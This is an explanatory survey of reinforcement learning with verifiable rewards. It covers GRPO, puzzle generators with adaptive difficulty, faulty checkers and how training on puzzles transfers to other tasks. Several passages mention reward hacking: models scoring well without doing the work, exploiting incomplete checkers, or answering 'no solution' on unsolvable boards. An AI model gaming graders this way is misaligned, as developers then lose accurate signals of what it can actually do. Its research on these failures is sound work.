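# Manufactured training environments for reinforcement learning: generated puzzles, simulated software and commissioned tasks

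## Why models need tasks that can be checked automatically

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it on models that have already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. They give the model tasks whose results a computer can score, such as solving an equation with a known solution or writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and train it on its own successes and failures. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

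This training requires many tasks and often a place where the model can carry them out, called an environment. The first large sets of tasks came from mathematics and programming. Researchers and companies have since begun to manufacture more by generating puzzles with computers, imitating websites and office software, and paying specialists to write assignments. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for an article published by the research group Epoch AI. They call making tasks and environments a key bottleneck in improving the models.

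### The training loop

In one round of training, the model receives a task and makes several attempts at it, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A grader scores each attempt. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. These small adjustments add up over thousands of rounds. The pass rate is the share of attempts at a task that the grader accepts.

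Reinforcement learning does not require anyone to show the model how to do the task. In supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative, the model imitates finished examples that somebody must first produce. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, skipped the imitation stage for an experimental model called R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would discover. But this training required a large number of attempts, all of which had to be marked. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five million attempts. At one minute per attempt, a person would need over forty working years to mark them all.

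A raw score is a poor guide to how much an attempt deserves reinforcing, since a success on an easy task means less than a success on a hard one. An earlier method trained a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the score that an attempt should get. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the second model and compared each attempt with the others in its group. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives every attempt a number called its advantage:

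advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The reward is the grader's score, usually 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the standard deviation measures how far the scores in the group spread out. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Two attempts lie 0.75 above the mean and six lie 0.25 below it, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each success therefore gets 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Rare successes count for more. A single success in eight would get +2.65, while four successes would get +1 each. (Some software computes the spread with a divisor of seven instead of eight, which turns the figures for two successes into +1.62 and −0.54.)

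The optimiser applies the same advantage to every word of the attempt, so a detour in a successful solution gets as much credit as an essential step. To keep any one round from changing the model too much, the optimiser caps the credit for a shift in probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight succeed, because every reward and the mean are then 1. The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so the version of the formula in *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant to prevent division by zero.

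Between these extremes, the signal varies in strength. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with right-or-wrong scores, the update equals the contrast between successful and failed attempts, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's scores. For k successes in G attempts, that multiplier is √(k(G − k))/G. In a group of eight, it is 0.5 for four successes, 0.43 for two, 0.33 for one, and zero for none or all.

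Wasted groups are common. If a model solves a task with probability p, all G attempts have the same result with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, so a model that solves a task one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts in a group about two thirds of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that the small model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. In groups of eight, 44% of the problems would be wasted. About 11% would be wasted at any group size, because the model had solved them in all 64 attempts or in none. These figures are for one model and one collection, and a stronger model would find more of the problems too easy.

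Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, dealt with this waste by discarding groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, then drawing more tasks until the batch was full. They also found that the number of tasks the model always solves keeps growing during training, so a fixed set of tasks becomes less useful over time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested retiring a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. To continue training, a developer needs tasks near the limit of what the model can do, and new ones as the model improves.

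### What an environment contains

An environment is the setting in which a model acts during training. It consists of the actions the model can take and the files, software or data those actions change. A task is one assignment in an environment, with an instruction, a starting state and a way to score the result. The grader is the program, person or other model that assigns the score. A checker is a program, such as a test suite or a Sudoku validator, that grades by a fixed rule.

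A working imitation of a spreadsheet program is an environment. One of its tasks might be to build a table of revenue by region from raw sales data, with a checker that compares the result with a reference solution. The same environment can be used for hundreds of other tasks. In programming, the environment is often a code repository as it was just before somebody fixed a bug. It commonly has a single task, fixing that bug, and the checker runs the tests. Many mathematics problems need no environment because the model uses no tools and only has to write down an answer.

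*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes answering from acting. It treats answering as a one-step decision problem, in which the model receives a prompt and the episode ends with its response. A model working in a repository or a simulated office observes only part of the situation. It acts, observes what changed, and acts again, and each new state depends on the previous state and the action. The reward may come only on completion, or the task may also give partial rewards for progress.

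People use these terms differently. Barber and Denain report that some people call a single software container with one task an environment, while others use the word for a collection of containers with many tasks. Traditional reinforcement learning theory counts the scoring rule as part of the environment and treats a task as just a starting state.

### Why mathematics and code came first

This kind of training came to wide notice on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced its o1 model. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematics students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) also reported that o1 kept improving as the company used more computing power for reinforcement learning. In January 2025 DeepSeek-AI described in detail how it had trained R1-Zero,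 whose score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The method used simple checks. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For competition programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. By the end of 2025, nearly every other major AI lab had models of this type (Willison, 2025). That December, Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training.

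DeepSeek's engineers chose not to use a reward model, a second model that learns to predict a score, for mathematics and programming tasks. They had observed that reward models are open to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the work well. They had no rule for scoring helpfulness in general conversation, so they used a reward model there, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. They also named writing as a kind of work for which dependable rewards are hard to build.

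Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* offers a general explanation of why some tasks suit this training. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a claim about a new diet might take years to test. Preparation can make checking easier, because a program with an answer key or a good test suite can check any number of solutions. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The ideal task has an agreed standard of success and a checker that works in seconds, handles many solutions at once, closely reflects real quality, and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

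Wei's claim is more a rule of thumb than a law. His main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, but nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check, so they would seldom reveal failures on work that is hard to check. The point about speed has firmer support. DeepSeek made little use of reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because the evaluations took too long to run, and R1 improved only modestly on its predecessor on those tasks.

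### Coverage and how to widen it

Coverage is the range of work for which a usable automatic score exists. R1-Zero's rule-based rewards covered mathematics, programming and logic, but not most of the work people do for a living.

There are three main ways to widen the range of tasks that can be checked automatically. Programmers can write generators that produce puzzles together with their checkers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) does this for more than 100 kinds of problem. Engineers can simulate software, such as a shop, a spreadsheet or a customer database, so that a program can inspect what the model did there. Companies can also pay people, often specialists, to write tasks and the means of scoring them. In practice these methods overlap. For example, a commissioned task about filing expenses needs a simulated expenses system.

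Even an automatic checker may assess only part of a task. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many different pieces of code can pass the same tests, and the checker gives them all the same score even though some are better engineered than others.

### What the tasks might add up to

Every new environment gives a model practice at particular tasks. Nobody can build an environment for every piece of work that people want done, so the whole effort depends on whether this practice also makes the model better at other tasks.

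*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that reinforcement learning will advance as language models did with GPT-3. Its authors write for Mechanize, a company that builds environments, so they have an interest in the answer. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers got the best results by fine-tuning a model separately for each language task. GPT-3 was trained on far more text and could pick up a new task from a few examples, often beating the specialised systems. Barnett and colleagues expect a similar change in reinforcement learning once developers train models across thousands of varied environments. They estimate that using as much computing power for this training as for training on text would require tasks worth roughly 10,000 years of human work.

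The more varied the training tasks, the more they should favour general habits over tricks that solve only one kind of puzzle, because breaking a problem into parts, checking a result and abandoning a bad approach help in nearly every environment. R1-Zero lends this some support. DeepSeek-AI rewarded the model only for correct answers and proper formatting, but it still learned to verify and revise its own reasoning. If such habits carry over to open-ended work, that work needs no checker of its own, because the model can apply skills it learned on other tasks.

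The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite conclusion from the trade in environments. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) writes that people do not rehearse every program they might one day use, yet AI developers were paying for environments that teach a model to navigate a browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that these purchases are pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do. If they won't, no list of tasks will be long enough, because most jobs require judgement and local knowledge every day, and these differ between firms. Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model for that. Patel answered that nobody will find it worthwhile to build a separate training loop for the way each laboratory prepares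 its slides, and then another for its next small task.

Much work lacks a checker because its results take years to appear, or because competent people disagree about what a good result is. Practice on tasks with clear answers leaves out those difficulties. Early results are consistent with this concern. OpenAI found that human judges preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks. In one stage of DeepSeek's training that focused on reasoning, the AIME score rose from 59% to 74%. On two tests of how well general answers please a judge, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

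The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Barnett and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning on a few narrow environments generalises poorly, and they doubt that their favoured kind of task, copying existing software from a specification, would by itself lead to the automation of all work. Patel grants that it makes sense to train a model once in common tools such as browsers and terminals. Patel's inference from what developers buy is also weaker than it looks, because a company whose customers work mostly in Excel has reason to train on Excel even if its models generalise well. Their main disagreement is whether training on a much wider variety of environments will improve generalisation, as it did with text. Researchers could gather evidence by keeping some environments out of training, training on more and more of the others, and measuring whether scores in the held-out environments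 rise and how fast the gain shrinks as the held-out tasks become less like the training tasks.

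## Puzzle generators and how they set difficulty

A procedural generator is a program that uses random numbers to make as many new tasks as a training run needs. It usually has settings that make the tasks easier or harder, so it is one way to keep a model supplied with tasks near the limit of its ability. Someone has to write the program, but each new task then takes almost no work.

### Template, generator and checker

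*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment of this kind as three parts, (I, P, R). I is an input template, a text with gaps in it. P is a problem generator, a program that chooses what fills the gaps. R is the checker. The generator takes a difficulty level d, a whole number that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. The paper calls this an environment even though the model only writes an answer and has nothing to act on.

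Sorting is about the simplest case. The template is an instruction to put a list of numbers in ascending order. At level d, the generator produces a list of roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ random numbers, which means three numbers at level 0, about eight at level 10 and about twenty at level 20. The checker sorts the same list with an ordinary sorting program and compares the results. An answer the checker cannot read as a list scores −1, and a list of the wrong length scores −0.5. Otherwise the score is (x/N)¹⁰, where N is the length of the list and x is the number of positions the model got right.

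The tenth power leaves little credit for a near miss. If the model swaps two numbers in a list of ten, eight positions are right and the score is 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11. Even this small amount can help when every attempt in a group fails, because some failures then score higher than others and the model can still learn from the group.

RLVE-Gym, a collection by Zeng and colleagues, has 400 environments, all written by hand. Many come from programming competitions, and others from logic puzzles, optimisation problems, textbook algorithms and basic mathematical operations. Sorting numbers doesn't require a language model, but Zeng and colleagues include such tasks so that the model practises the reasoning involved. They compare this to teaching a child to multiply by hand when calculators exist.

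### Ways to get a reliable checker

Many environments rely only on the checker being able to run programs while the model, during this training, cannot. One of the 400 adapts a problem from China's 2018 national programming olympiad about counting the orderings of a list that meet certain conditions. Contestants had to write a program that finds the count, but the model has to find it by reasoning in text. The checker gets the count by running a program that solves the original problem. This approach works wherever somebody already has a correct solver that runs fast enough.

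When solving a puzzle is slow or impossible, a generator can start from the solution and work backwards. For Sudoku, it takes a completed grid, shuffles it in ways that keep it valid (for instance, swapping rows within a band or exchanging all the 3s and 7s), and blanks out some cells. Another environment requires a Hamiltonian path, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. The generator puts the points in a random order, adds a one-way link from each point to the next, then adds random links to hide the route. Every task made this way has a solution, without any program having to search for it.

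A puzzle built backward from a solution may have other solutions too. A Sudoku with too many blanks has several completions, and the extra links in a network may allow other routes. If the checker compared answers with the stored solution, it would reject some correct ones. Zeng and colleagues therefore have the checker test the conditions of the puzzle directly. This is practical because many solutions are far easier to verify than to find. To verify a path through N points, a program checks that each point appears once and that the N − 1 links exist. No known method for finding such a path is fast on every large network.

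However, the checker has to test every condition of the puzzle. If a Sudoku checker tested only the rows, columns and boxes, a model could pass every time by giving the same memorised grid. The checker must also confirm that the answer keeps the printed clues.

With backward construction and direct verification combined, the builder does not have to solve the tasks. Zeng and colleagues see this as a long-term route to training models on problems that people cannot easily solve and therefore cannot demonstrate.

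### A worked example

Integration shows all the parts together. The generator builds a random function F(x) as a tree of d + 2 nodes, each of which is an operation, a function, a variable or a number. At level 2 the tree has four nodes, which might form x·sin(x): a multiplication sign, an x, a sine, and the x inside the sine. A standard algebra package then differentiates it:

F′(x) = sin(x) + x·cos(x)

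The template gives the model this derivative, and the model must answer with any function that has it. Finding such a function is harder than differentiating one.

Suppose it answers x·sin(x) + 7. The checker differentiates the answer, the constant vanishes, and the result equals the derivative in the task, so the attempt scores +1. Comparing the answer with the stored x·sin(x) would have marked it wrong. Another attempt might integrate only the sine and write −x·cos(x). Its derivative is x·sin(x) − cos(x), which does not match, so it scores 0. An answer that the software cannot parse as a formula scores −1. Comparing derivatives takes some care because the same function can be written in different ways, such as sin(2x) and 2·sin(x)·cos(x).

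The generator picks the answer first and differentiates it to get the problem, because differentiation follows mechanical rules and always succeeds. If it instead picked a random function and asked for its integral, it would eventually pick something like e^(−x²), which has no antiderivative made from ordinary functions, and neither the model nor the algebra package could write down an answer.

Working backwards also affects which problems the model is trained on. At low levels, every integral from this generator has a compact answer, because the generator started from a small tree. Integrals in engineering or physics may not have one, and the model gets no practice in recognising when no neat answer exists, which is part of the skill.

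### The main collections

Reasoning Gym, a library by Stojanovski and colleagues, sorts its roughly 100 generators into ten groups. The largest group has 32 generators for step-by-step procedures such as rotating a matrix or sorting words, while games have 18 and code has only two. Each generator has up to three kinds of settings. Difficulty parameters control complexity, such as the number of points in a network, the degree of a polynomial or the length of a word. Structural parameters change the form of the problem, such as the number of dimensions or the types of constraint. Stylistic parameters change only the presentation. In one family of logic puzzles, some islanders always tell the truth and the rest always lie. The number of islanders is a difficulty parameter. The names for the two types, such as knights and knaves or sages and fools, are a stylistic parameter, and varying them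 makes it harder for a model to rely on familiar wording.

The library comes with easy and hard configurations for testing, which often differ in problem size. When the task is to read out a matrix in a spiral, the easy setting has 2 to 10 rows and the hard one has 25 to 50, so a model may have to copy out as many as 2,500 numbers in the right order. From easy to hard, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 61.8% on code, 29.6% on graph problems and 11.8% on geometry. Stojanovski and colleagues interpret these drops as evidence that the models' abilities were shallow and may have rested on solution templates. That may be right, but a task like the spiral mostly tests whether a model can track its position through a long sequence, and a model that knows the procedure perfectly could still skip a number. The easy and hard settings are also identical for at least one task, splitting a string into palindromes.

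*SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) covers 35 kinds of logic task, 33 with generators written for the project and two with data from existing collections. Its main contribution on difficulty is a way to choose each task's settings before training. The upper limit is the highest settings at which DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini still succeeded at least once in ten tries. The lower limit is the lowest settings at which ordinary chat models succeeded on no more than half of their attempts.

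They then made two fixed sets, one of 33,000 harder tasks for a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) and one of 16,000 easier tasks for a model with 7 billion. Even at the easier settings, the smaller model never solved eight of the 35 kinds of task during training, including Minesweeper, so Liu and colleagues removed them from its set. These difficulty limits reflect what the leading models of early 2025 could do, so anyone training a stronger model has to find new ones.

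*Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) similarly gives each of its 36 tasks a generator with adjustable difficulty and a rule-based checker. The tasks fall into seven categories, which *SAT-RL* (2026) lists as arithmetic, cryptography, graphs, grids, logic, search and sequential puzzles such as sliding tiles.

All of these work in text, but *TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to pictures. It has 520 environments: 144 on charts and diagrams, 131 on mathematics, 111 on spatial reasoning, 104 on patterns and logic, and 30 on counting. To produce a task, the program first sets the type of problem for the chosen level, such as finding the third angle of a triangle. It draws two angles at random, say 55° and 70°, and computes the answer, 55°. It then draws the triangle, with the third corner marked "x=?", and picks one of several wordings for the question. The checker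 never has to interpret the picture because the program has already computed the answer. For robustness, the program also tilts, blurs or otherwise degrades about three images in ten.

TRON's levels run from 0 to 9, and a higher level can change the reasoning a task requires as well as its size. Angle problems, for example, grow from one step to a chain of four. To test whether higher levels are harder, Yang and colleagues gave tasks from four levels to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that can read images. Before any training on TRON, its average pass rate was 72.8% at level 0, 59.9% at level 3, 48.0% at level 6 and 41.3% at level 9. The levels do get harder, but not by very much. A small model with no TRON training already solves two in five tasks at level 9, which leaves a stronger model little room to improve.

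### Why difficulty has to fit the model

If a model solves a task with probability p, its chance of at least one success in G independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ

With a pass rate of 2%, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. The table gives the chance for other combinations of pass rate and number of attempts.

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
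|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% | over 99% |

Making extra attempts is an inefficient way to get a success on a task that is much too hard. At a pass rate of 0.1%, all of 128 attempts fail about seven times out of eight. If the trainer makes the task easier, so that the pass rate rises to 5%, 16 attempts are more likely than not to include a success. A generator lets the trainer do this by changing a setting, whereas with a fixed set of problems the trainer can only search for suitable ones.

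The difficulty level has to be set separately for each environment, because one step up changes some puzzles much more than others. In RLVE-Gym, one step up in sorting makes the list about 10% longer, while going from level 0 to level 1 in Sudoku raises the largest possible grid from 4×4 to 9×9.

### How RLVE adjusts the level

Zeng and colleagues let the model's own results set the level, separately for each environment. Every environment has a range of levels in use and two counters, one for attempts and one for correct attempts. The procedure goes as follows:

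1. Start with a range that contains only level 0, and with both counters at zero.
2. To make a task, pick an environment at random, then pick a level at random from its current range. The model makes its attempts, 16 in these experiments.
3. If the task came from the highest level in the range, add its attempts to the first counter and the correct ones to the second. Ignore tasks from lower levels.
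4. After each update of the model, see whether the first counter has reached eight times the number of attempts per task, which here is 128. If so, divide correct attempts by total attempts.
5. If the result is at least 90%, add the next level to the top of the range. If the range now covers more than four levels, drop the lowest one.
6. Set both counters back to zero, whether or not the range moved, and continue.

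With exactly 128 attempts counted, 116 correct answers (90.6%) are enough to move up, but 115 (89.8%) are not. The range grows from level 0 alone to levels 0–1, 0–2 and 0–3, then slides to 1–4, 2–5 and so on, with no highest level. It includes some lower levels so that the model keeps practising them, and it is limited to four levels so that the lower ones don't leave too little practice at the new one.

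With a threshold of 90%, once the range is full, three quarters of the tasks come from levels where the model has already scored 90% or better. These tasks can still be useful with 16 attempts at each. If the model solves each task at some level nine times out of ten, all 16 attempts succeed with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. The other 81% of groups contain at least one failure to learn from, although the signal from each is weaker than at a 50% pass rate, where it is strongest. The share of groups with no failures grows quickly as the pass rate rises, reaching nearly three quarters at 98%.

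The procedure never lowers the range, even if the model gets worse at something while it trains on other environments. A lucky run can also raise the range too early, and because the test repeats until the model passes, a model slightly below the threshold will eventually pass. This does limited damage, since most tasks still come from the lower levels. It is a more serious problem if level 0 is too hard, because the procedure has no easier tasks.

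### Moving ranges against fixed ones

Zeng and colleagues tested the procedure by training Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model with no previous training in reasoning, on sorting alone and then on multiplication alone. They compared the moving range with fixed ranges of levels 0–1, 0–20 and 0–100. For each run they tracked the share of useful tasks, those on which the attempts did not all get the same score. They also tested the model on 4,000 new problems from the same environment, spread over levels 0 to 19, and on 2,500 problems from 50 held-out environments.

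With levels 0–1, the share of useful tasks eventually fell to zero. The model had mastered everything the generator could produce at those levels, so learning stopped even though the supply of tasks was unlimited. With a high upper limit, there was always something left to learn, but useful tasks were much rarer than with the moving range, so the model did worse on both tests.

The widest range was a weak baseline in sorting. The formula for list length gives about 41,000 numbers at level 100. From about level 84 upward, the list contains more numbers than the 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model could write in one answer, so roughly a sixth of the tasks were impossible for any model. Levels 0–20 were a fairer comparison and even had an advantage, because the test problems from the same environment came from almost exactly those levels. The moving range still did as well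 or better on that test. Its main benefit is therefore that it finds a suitable range without anyone knowing it beforehand, though in a single environment someone who guessed well could come close with a fixed range.

Guessing a suitable range of levels is much harder with hundreds of environments. In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments with moving ranges. After 400 training steps, the highest level in use varied from 0 in some environments to 12 in others. They then trained the same models with levels 0–20 in every environment. All four did worse on the held-out environments, in large part because 8 of the 21 levels were higher than any the moving ranges had reached. A lower maximum would have wasted less training, but no single maximum could suit environments whose highest levels differed by as much as 12.

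Stojanovski and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same idea. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, to spell words backwards. One run began with three-letter words and increased the length whenever performance over 20 training steps exceeded 70%. The other run used words of all lengths from the start. The model trained on the gradual schedule learned faster and finished with higher accuracy on 500 new words, including the longest ones. The test covered only one easy skill and one small model, but its result agrees with RLVE's, which came from a different threshold and a different rule for moving up. Yang and colleagues adopted the RLVE approach for TRON but did not test it there against fixed levels.

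### Where generators break

Unlike a mistake in a single hand-written task, a mistake in a generator spoils every task of that kind, and the model may train on thousands of them before anyone notices the mistake.

Sometimes a puzzle's instructions are inconsistent. In Reasoning Gym's task of finding the shortest path through a grid, the prompt first requires a list of directions, such as "right right down", but its last instruction is to find the length of the path. The stored answer in the published example is "up right right". A model that answered 3 would have followed the last instruction correctly but not matched the stored answer.

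The most detailed account of such faults concerns Enigmata. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, wanted to use it for experiments on training methods and first reviewed its generators and checkers. In five puzzle families, the stated rules did not match what the checker tested. In Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the rules required every intermediate result to be a positive whole number, but 27.2% of Enigmata's own solutions broke this rule. The instructions for Light Up, a puzzle about placing lamps on a grid, left out the requirement that every empty cell be lit, so a model could follow them exactly and still fail.

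Other generators produced degenerate tasks, meaning tasks that look normal but have no answer, no single answer or a trivial one. The fifteen-puzzle is a tray of numbered tiles that the player slides into order. Half of all arrangements are impossible to solve, so the generator included a test to exclude them. The test had two sign errors, and 3,070 of 6,024 boards were unsolvable, about the share expected with no test. A model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the marks. Xu and colleagues fixed the generator by starting from the finished arrangement and making moves away from it, which guarantees a solution.

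They also removed 498 training tasks about inferring a function from examples, because the examples fitted more than one answer. They discarded all the crosswords because the generator had filled the grids with made-up strings of letters, and only 2.8% of the training puzzles had a real word for every entry. A further 13,664 training tasks were duplicates. A generator's settings may not allow enough variety at low levels to keep producing new tasks. The olympiad problem in RLVE-Gym gives the model an ordering of d + 3 numbers, so at level 0 there are only six different tasks, one for each ordering of three numbers. A model could memorise the answers to all six and move up without learning the method.

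The most widespread problems were in the checkers. Xu and colleagues fixed defects in the checkers of 13 of the 36 families, many of which caused correct answers to be rejected. The magic square checker did not accept negative numbers, so it rejected 48.8% of its own reference answers. The Hamiltonian path checker rejected "no path" even when that was correct. The checkers for Light Up and one other family accepted only a single stored solution, although others were valid. In a puzzle about ordering cars for painting, the reference answer came from a rule of thumb that a good solver could beat, so the checker marked better answers wrong. Two checkers for arithmetic puzzles had the opposite fault and accepted operations that the rules did not allow, which invites reward hacking.

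Such a defect adds noise and trains the model to avoid correct reasoning. It also interferes with adaptive difficulty. If a checker rejects half of all correct answers, the pass rate cannot reach 90% however good the model becomes, and the environment stays at the same level for the rest of the run. From the outside, this looks the same as an environment that is too hard.

Simple automatic tests find some of these faults. For TRON, Yang and colleagues generated 16 tasks from each environment and confirmed that the image was not blank, that the checker accepted the correct answer and that it rejected a fixed wrong one. Of the 520 environments, 502 received the top grade for quality, and the team rewrote the other 18. These tests would have exposed the faulty magic-square checker but missed the one for Light Up, whose only fault was that it rejected valid answers other than the stored one.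 To find that fault, someone has to produce a second correct solution or check the code against the puzzle's rules.

This is one reason Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 of their environments by hand, after finding that language models did not produce dependable ones without human help. *AutoLogi* (2025) used models such as GPT-4 to write both the puzzles and the checkers, and about 3% of the checking results were wrong.

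Careful programming can remove these faults, but it cannot produce a generator for every kind of work. Stojanovski and colleagues say that domains requiring extensive knowledge or creativity are hard to capture, particularly where answers have no fixed structure. Zeng and colleagues say much the same about creative writing and research reports. Such work is hard to score, and it is also unclear how to define its difficulty levels, since a longer essay is not necessarily harder to write in the way that a longer list is harder to sort.

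## What training on puzzles improves

Training on puzzles is useful mainly if it also makes the model better at other tasks, an effect researchers call transfer. They measure it by comparing the model's scores on held-out tasks before and after training. Most experiments find some transfer, but the amount varies with the model, the puzzles and even the wording of the prompt.

### From one kind of puzzle to another

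Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one Reasoning Gym category, then tested it on another task from the same category. Scores rose in all five categories they tried, by 11.7 percentage points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithmic tasks, 6.3 in arithmetic, 3.3 in games and 2.0 in cognition, a group of pattern-recognition tasks. The smaller gains are weak evidence, because each test had only 50 problems, run three times, and a two-point gain is one more problem solved per run on average.

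They then trained on one category and tested on others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a dash where they reported no result.

| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithmic tasks | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithmic | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
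| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| ARC | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |

Training on algorithmic tasks produced the largest gain, 29 points in algebra. Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that skill at following procedures carries over to mathematics. On ARC tasks, where the model must infer a rule from pairs of example grids, scores fell by about two points after training on algebra or games.

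The model's reward on the games levelled off early in training, yet its algebra score rose by 21.8 points. A model that learned little about the games can't have carried much game skill over to algebra. It may have picked up a general habit, such as working more carefully. Or it may have learned to put its answer where the scoring program can find it, since the training also rewarded correct formatting. The test scores count only correct answers, but the program has to find an answer before marking it correct.

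The format of a prompt can affect a trained model's test score more than any skill it learned. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on knights-and-knaves puzzles with a prompt that tells the model to mark its reasoning and its answer separately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the trained model scored 73.2% with that prompt and 1.8% with Qwen's usual one.

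They also trained the base version of the model, which has had no practice in following instructions. Before training, it solved 0.3% of the logic puzzles in a test called ZebraLogicBench. Training on logic puzzles raised this to between 31% and 35%, but training only on programming also raised it to 31%, about where the instruction-following version started. Most of the improvement on this test probably came from the base model learning to answer in the required form.

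### The trouble with Qwen models

Stojanovski and colleagues also tested whether training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks improves ordinary mathematics. They trained two models of the same size and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K. On MATH, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 48.5% to 58.2% after 600 training steps, while Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 45.1% to 46.2% despite training for 800.

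Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.67 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of roughly √(0.66² + 0.67²), or 0.94. The Llama gain is little more than one standard error and could easily be chance. The Qwen gain is about ten standard errors, so that model did improve on the test, though it is less clear that the puzzles were the reason.

Rulin Shao and colleagues cast doubt on results like this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, a newer exam.

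There are several competing explanations. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far the optimiser can shift probabilities. They argue that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen tends to reason in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems.

Other researchers think Qwen's training data already included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. On a benchmark that could not have been in either model's training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that random rewards shift the model from reasoning towards retrieving stored answers.

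On a third account, any sufficiently strong model can benefit from random rewards, because the bias from clipping is too small to matter and some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mostly change how varied the model's output is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2, taken from different points in its original training, on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, so they must depend on something about the model itself, not only on the quality of the attempts.

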